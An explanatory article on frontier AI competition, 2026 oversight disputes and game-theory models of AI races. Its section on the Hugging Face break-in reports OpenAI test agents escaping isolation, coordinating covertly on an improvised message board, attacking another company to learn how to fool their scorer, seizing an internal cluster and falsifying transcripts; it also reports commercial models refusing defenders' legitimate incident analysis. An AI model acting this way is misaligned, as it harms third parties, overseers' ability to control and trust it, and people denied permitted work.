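# Competitive pressure and calls for government oversight of frontier AI

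## Who builds frontier AI, and the 2026 incidents behind the debate

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models. Scientists, members of the public and, recently, the heads of some of those companies have asked governments to oversee the work, slow it or halt it. Others argue that AI development is a race, and that no company or country can risk falling behind its rivals. The dispute is several years old, but two events in 2026 brought it to the White House. In April, the American company Anthropic disclosed that its newest model could find and exploit hidden flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, AI agents being tested at its rival OpenAI broke into another company's computers, though no human had told them to.

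### How developers make and release a frontier model

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from translation to programming. Developers build a model by training a large network of simple processing units on examples, rather than by writing out its rules by hand. The network stores what it learns in the strengths of the connections between units, called weights.

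This learning process is called training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rewards good outputs, and the weights are adjusted to make such outputs more likely. The cost of the chips helps explain why so few companies compete at the frontier.

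An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. For example, a chatbot suggests how to fix a faulty program, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it and tries again if it fails. Developers often run large numbers of agents at once.

A developer can keep a model for internal use, sell access to it over the internet or publish its weights. Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. Abilities also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, as Bengio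 and colleagues point out, but it helps other developers catch up, even with models whose weights are secret.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where the score used in training only approximates what the developer wants. A model can learn to raise the score in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but it can become a security incident when a capable agent has access to other people's computers.

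Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and builds its successor entirely by itself, and says nobody has reached that point because people still choose which problems are worth working on. Still, if models speed up the development of better models, developers have a reason to hurry, because a small lead might become a large one. The time available for safety work might also shrink, which is a reason to slow down.

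### The companies and governments involved

Companies build nearly all frontier AI systems. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details, such as the size of the training data, for several of their largest models.

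Stanford HAI (2026) gives a rough ranking of developers using Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare rival models' answers and vote. In March 2026 the top four companies were American: Anthropic (1,503 points), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Two Chinese companies, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424), came next. The scale works like chess ratings, so the 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about six times in ten. But votes on everyday questions are a poor test of the hardest work, where American companies keep a lead that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, puts at some months. Other frontier developers include Meta and Microsoft in the United States and the makers of the GLM and Kimi models in China. Several of the Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

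The American and Chinese governments therefore have the most power over this work. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30, double their total from the year before (The Next Web, 2026). The European Union has a law on AI, and Britain runs an AI Security Institute that tests new models, but none of the six companies at the top of the Arena table is based in either place.

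### Two opposing claims

One claim is that governments must be able to inspect frontier AI development and, if necessary, slow or stop it. The developers do not fully understand their own models and cannot reliably control them. A company is also a poor judge of the safety of a product it wants to sell, and if something goes badly wrong, people who had no say will be harmed.

The other claim is that whoever slows down will be overtaken by someone less careful. A company that waits loses customers and investors to competitors, and the dangerous model appears anyway. A country may also lose military and economic power to a rival if it waits. President Donald Trump has summed up this view as "whoever wins AI wins," Kumari reports.

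Many people in the industry would like everyone to slow down but do not dare to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this position to the prisoner's dilemma.

### The Mythos disclosure and Washington's response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its effect on computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over a few weeks Mythos found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, many of them critical, and nearly all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. Mythos could also work out how to exploit such flaws, so a criminal gang or hostile state with a similar model could use it to attack banks, hospitals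 or power grids. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Anthropic's account of its own product deserves some suspicion, because an alarming capability is also an advertisement, but the programmers responsible took the flaws it described seriously enough to patch them. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capability by 5 May. So the capability was real, and Anthropic's restraint had given defenders about a month. In its announcement, Anthropic had asked governments to help assess and reduce the risks, but had also called on the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead.

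The Trump administration had seemed unlikely to oversee AI developers. On his first day in office, Trump revoked his predecessor's order asking developers to run safety evaluations, and early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Mythos prompted the White House to start planning a formal role for government in vetting new models, and the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, thought it "really quite likely" that testing would extend to every AI company.

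In May Trump cancelled an executive order that he said could have hurt American competitiveness, and on 2 June he signed one with weaker requirements. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) traced the changes largely to David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House AI czar, who argued for a shorter testing period and for keeping it voluntary. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

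Ten days later the government took a frontier model off the market anyway, using a different law. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). The company could comply only by cutting off all its customers, and did so that night.

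The government feared that attackers could use prompts to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow trick, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected that this decision had not followed a transparent process set out in statute.

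The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of rating such weaknesses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle the dispute. The affair is awkward for both sides of the debate because the government had just disclaimed any power to license models, yet it stopped one within hours, in a letter that gave no details of its concern.

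### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. It said the intruder appeared to be a system of autonomous AI agents. Its public models showed no sign of tampering. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that when staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines.

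Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were its own. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to test how well several of its models could attack software. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers. OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers.

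OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway.

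METR's account of the agents' motive differed from OpenAI's first account. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but their reasoning shows they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. So they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and Hugging Face looked like a place to find out. In fact, the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI later observed that the whole campaign did not improve the agents' scores. This was reward hacking on an unprecedented scale, and it can be explained without supposing any hostility to people.

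These findings have limits, most of which METR spells out. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the week from 7 to 13 July. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR reports that any redaction important to its conclusions was explained. Some of the evidence was suspect because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

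*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first improvised message between agents to 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed such activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The alarm that led to their discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it might have to pace the growth of its models' abilities to keep safeguards ahead of them.

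The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The June executive order would not have covered it, even if OpenAI had volunteered to participate fully, because the order gives the government access to models only shortly before release. Oversight meant to catch similar incidents would also need access to training and internal testing, which companies guard far more closely.

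In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the incident and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for deciding that development had to slow. He had seen little sense in proposals to slow down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. He granted that the July agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, which makes it harder to attribute the break-in to one company's carelessness. By the time he wrote, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to help them slow down together.

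## What the petitions and expert statements ask for

The employees who petitioned Washington in July 2026 asked for help building the means to slow AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Deseret News (2026) mistakenly reported that the signatories wanted to slow development until humans could be sure of controlling the models. The mistake is easy to make because campaigners and journalists have used "pause", "slowdown" and "ban" almost interchangeably since 2023. It matters because a sound objection to one of these proposals often doesn't apply to the others.

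### Five requests that people confuse

A pause halts the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing slows improvements in capabilities, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. For instance, requiring developers to test each new model for three months before using it to build the next one would be a form of pacing.

A prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met bans one kind of system entirely. It has no fixed end date, and anyone who wants to build the system must first show that the conditions hold. A company could comply and still train a better model every month, as long as none of its models were of the prohibited kind.

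Under approval before release, a government body tests a finished model and can refuse to let the company sell it. Amodei stood apart from the rest of the industry in calling for this kind of mandatory vetting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to evaluate models before their broad release. Like the June executive order, neither scheme would have covered the unreleased prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack.

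Governments can also build the means to slow AI development later, while it continues at full speed for now. These might include ways to check what a company is training, legal powers to intervene, and agreements with other countries.

The requests also differ in what they ask a developer to do if its competitors carry on. Unconditional restraint means stopping regardless of what others do. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, which forced the company to pause its own model training, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by Axios. Conditional restraint means stopping only if rivals also stop, so it requires a way to verify that they have. Preparing an option to stop involves no promise to do so, and some people who favour it hope never to use it.

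The fear of falling behind is a serious objection to unconditional restraint. It is a weaker objection to conditional restraint, where the main difficulty is checking what rivals are doing, and a very weak one to preparation, because working out how a slowdown might operate doesn't require anyone to give up a lead.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Open Letter* (2023), a press notice about the campaign. The first to sign was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI. Fortune (2023) also named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak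 among the signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

The letter did deal briefly with rivals. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not explain which governments would act or what would happen if a developer abroad refused. The letter did not bind its signatories, and within four months Musk, one of them, had announced his own frontier AI company, xAI.

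On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was easy to sign because it had no addressee, proposed no measure and did not mention competition. The signatures showed that people inside the field worried about extinction too, but readers could not tell from the statement whether the signatories wanted a pause, licensing or simply more research money.

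### Red lines and a prohibition in 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviors and uses. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Suggested examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Red lines are narrow prohibitions, so developers may keep improving their models as long as they don't cross them. The signatories wanted robust enforcement but left governments to work out how to detect violations and respond to them.

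A month later the Future of Life Institute returned with a much broader demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. An early count on the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

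The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from both left and right, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Prince Harry also signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers wrote that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems, but objected to companies pursuing something far more dangerous without public consent.

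The statement does not address what to do about rivals who do not comply. It is not addressed to anyone, although only governments could enforce a prohibition, and it does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Leaving these matters out is why a short text can attract both bishops and computer scientists. But it contains no answer for anyone who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and still opposes a ban because China would ignore it.

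Developers do not know in advance exactly what a training run will produce, so a ban on superintelligence would have to stop them some distance short of it. The signatories do not specify that distance. A large margin would make the ban work much like a pause on today's frontier models, while companies could still race up to the limit if the margin were small.

### Anthropic, the open-weight companies and the employees, summer 2026

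On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. It made the call as it disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing. Anthropic also argued that the world lacked the tools to pace this kind of acceleration, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The proposal made Anthropic's restraint depend on that of other developers, and the company continued to train models.

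Much of the industry was more worried about restrictions. On 24 July Microsoft led a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. It was signed by 235 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises their argument that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let many researchers look for and fix flaws.

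The companies also defended distillation, calling it a widely used way to improve models. If followers can copy a leader's abilities cheaply, the leader has less room to slow down before they catch up. Anthropic did not sign. In a reply three days later, it denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret.

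In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, the employees ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The focus on automated AI development narrows the request considerably. The signatories were chiefly worried about AI systems taking over AI research, and they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", without claiming that it needs the time now.

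The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,376 by mid-August, according to Deseret News. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, shows 533 signatories at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The researcher Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of launch day, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced these figures and noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

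The signatories were a minority of the workforce, though a senior one. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. That may explain why the text places so little burden on the companies. The companies' involvement also makes it more striking that the signatories wrote that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Employees well placed to know were confirming that the competitive argument describes how their employers behave, and they treated it as a reason for governments to step in.

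The signatories disagreed about what to do if a rival refuses to take part. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote beside the signature that America should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. Moore wanted any scheme to be enforceable and to deny an advantage to countries that stay out. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, raised the possibility of an indefinite ban. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

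Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too mild. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the merits but defended the softer wording, arguing that "stop" would have lost many signatures. He was probably right, since Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

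Some signatories were nervous about the tools for a slowdown. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI start-up, pointed out that many proposals would put control of AI into a few hands. Drago signed anyway, believing that a mechanism governments invent during a crisis would probably be worse than one they design beforehand. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wanted much more clarity about what "pacing" means. The statement leaves the term unclear, so two people could sign it with quite different policies in mind.

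### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal to staff

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, decided that waiting for governments was not enough. Coxon, aged 27, had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post reported by Fortune (2026). Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race", a phrase CTech also quoted.

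Coxon addressed other researchers rather than a government, urging them to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down because the work is "happening anyway". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon had in mind pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some capability advances. Both are forms of joint restraint.

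The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but Coxon disclosed no particular wrongdoing. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, and Fortune complained that the public would not learn from the post what to do. Lichtenberg (2026) added that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

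Coxon's testimony is still worth something because it was costly to give. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of the Anthropic shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

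Bengio (2026) went further on 8 October in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. The letter confronts the argument about rivals more directly than any of the other documents. Bengio describes one version in which China must not be first to achieve recursive self-improvement, and another in which each American company believes it must get there before its competitors because only it can be trusted. Bengio rejects both, arguing that it hardly matters who wins because no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely.

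That reply works only if the danger is about equal whoever gets there first. Someone who thinks one company is twice as careful as the next has a reason to want it in front, even if its own chances are poor. Bengio grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all the information and resources that people inside the companies have. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. The letter invites readers to work with Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

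### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been useful

Anyone who proposes a delay has to explain what people would do with the extra time. Amodei objected that researchers could learn too little from the models of 2023. This has some force because alignment research depends heavily on experiment. Researchers find a model that misbehaves, work out why, and test a remedy. In 2023 nobody had a group of agents that would break out of a test and conspire to fool the scorer, so nobody could have studied one. Chips and methods would also have kept improving during a six-month halt, and companies might have made a bigger jump once it ended.

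Some people who accept this argument about the past now favour slowing AI development to gain time. A commentator whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Nick used to compare a slowdown to slightly delaying a roller coaster. Nick changed position after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks that six more months might decide the outcome. On this view, the value of a month's delay depends on how much safety work researchers can do in it, and that amount has risen sharply.

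The Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint over capabilities. Restraint does not make models safer by itself, but it helps if the other two catch up while it lasts. Staff at the companies report that safety and evaluation work is falling behind. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote alongside the July statement that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Zachary Kenton of Google thought better methods of overseeing AI were achievable with more research and time.

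The objection was weaker than it looked, even for 2023. Besides laboratory work during the six months, the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to set up capable regulators. Neither the rules nor the regulators required a more powerful model. In July 2026 the employees were still writing that the world lacks the tools to pace development, and three years of work on those tools would have been valuable.

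But nobody needed a pause to begin that work. Governments did not finish it in more than three years without a pause, so another six months might not have been enough either. The employees' 2026 request would have been the better one to make in 2023.

### Can a signatory keep training stronger models?

Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Joseph commented that the models do more of the team's work every month, that this has greatly increased the rate of progress, and that it seems prudent to be able to slow down. Signing is consistent with leading pre-training, because Joseph asked for the option to slow down and did not claim that the time had come to use it.

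David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, wrote of being "quite afraid" of every path that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a signatory, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. People with views like these can keep working without contradicting themselves only if they are willing to hold back if others do and believe that stopping alone would achieve little. As Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic put it, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

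That is probably true of any one employee, since Anthropic would replace a single engineer within weeks. It is much less true of the signatories together, because on Trask's figures they made up almost a tenth of Anthropic's staff, and the company could not easily replace them all at once. Employees could promise to stop certain work if enough others at their own and rival companies did the same. The July statement contains no such pledge. In an interview with Time that The Bhutanese carried, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

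The tools that the signatories want will be useless if automated research takes off before anyone has built them. Jason Wolfe, who signed from OpenAI, wrote that many experts think an explosion in AI capabilities is plausible within two years. An employee who agrees and works on automating AI research is reducing the time that the petition was meant to secure. The conflict is smaller for someone who expects the takeoff in twenty years, or whose job is to test models for dangerous behaviour.

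So an employee can sign and keep training stronger models without contradiction, but signing doesn't justify the training. Someone who believes the race is already too dangerous needs a separate reason to stay in it, usually that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead.

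## Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

Each company's decision to stay in the race depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, to work out when competing AI companies would cut back on safety and when they would voluntarily slow down. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how dangerous the race is and how much the companies know about each other.

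### A race between two companies

Imagine two equally matched companies that must each choose between pacing and racing. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. If both companies pace, each gets 3. If one races alone, it takes the other's customers and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 1.

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess when both would have done better to keep quiet. It is the simplest kind of collective-action problem, in which everyone would prefer that all hold back, but each has reason not to do so alone.

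Now suppose that racing might cause a disaster that hurts both companies equally. Let x be each company's expected loss if one of them races, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. If both race, the expected loss rises to 1.5x, because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one.

| What the company and its rival do | Company's payoff | x = 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
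| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The company races alone | 4 − x | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| The company paces and the rival races | −x | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 − 1.5x | 0.25 | −1.25 | −3.5 |

If its rival is pacing, a company gains by racing only if x is below 1, because 4 − x must be more than 3. If its rival is racing, x must be below 2, because 1 − 1.5x must be more than −x.

When x is below 1, the danger is too small to change what the companies do, and they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. When x is between 1 and 2, each company wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will turn up. When x is above 2, each company paces even if its rival races, because racing too would add more danger than it is worth.

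The last result holds only if a second racer makes a disaster more likely. If the expected loss were x whether one company raced or both did, a company with a racing rival would lose x either way, so the risk would give it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which mainly models the United States and China, finds for roughly this reason that the shared risk cancels out and deters nobody.

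### How much a company must trust its rival

In an assurance game, a company that is sure its rival will pace has no reason to cheat, but it is hard to be sure. With x at 1.2, a company in the example should pace only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. With x at 1.5, a one-in-three chance is enough. So companies that take the danger more seriously need less trust in each other.

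*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison that journalists and industry figures usually make. In the essay's model, a developer whose rival has stopped can also stop, which changes nothing, or it can build superintelligence alone and either win or cause a catastrophe. Stopping is better if the probability of catastrophe times the harm exceeds the probability of success times the prize.

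The switch from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game therefore depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If they are equally large, the probability of catastrophe must exceed 50% before a developer would rather stop. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more.

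A developer whose rival has stopped cannot lose the race, so how bad losing would be does not affect whether it is better off stopping too. But the worse losing would be, the more a developer risks by stopping first, and the more it needs to trust its rival to follow. Someone who dreads a rival's victory could therefore accept everything in the essay and still keep racing.

Company leaders sometimes talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks committed neither man to anything, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause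 that bound everyone. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he expected at least one rival to cheat.

### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

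A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e at 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These two effects balance when safety equals µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is the highest capability a team can have. At this equilibrium, no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when capability mostly decides the race.

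Knowledge about capabilities usually raises the probability of disaster. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution, and the probability is zero. The formulas give 33% if each team knows its own capability and 42% if everyone's capabilities are public. For five teams, the probabilities in these three cases are 60%, 67% and 67%. When capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes great risks if the second team is close behind.

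Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions in which adding teams reduces the risk. This happens when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many teams.

Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model, and companies can reduce it by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that agree beforehand to split the prize. Companies gain most from joining such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, and they can still gain if they make the agreement after the race has begun.

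In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that more competitors make the race riskier, but for a different reason. In their model, companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

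Above a certain number of companies, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the companies themselves, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The same happens in the invented example. With x at 1.5, two racing companies each get −1.25, but a company that paces while its rival races gets −1.5.

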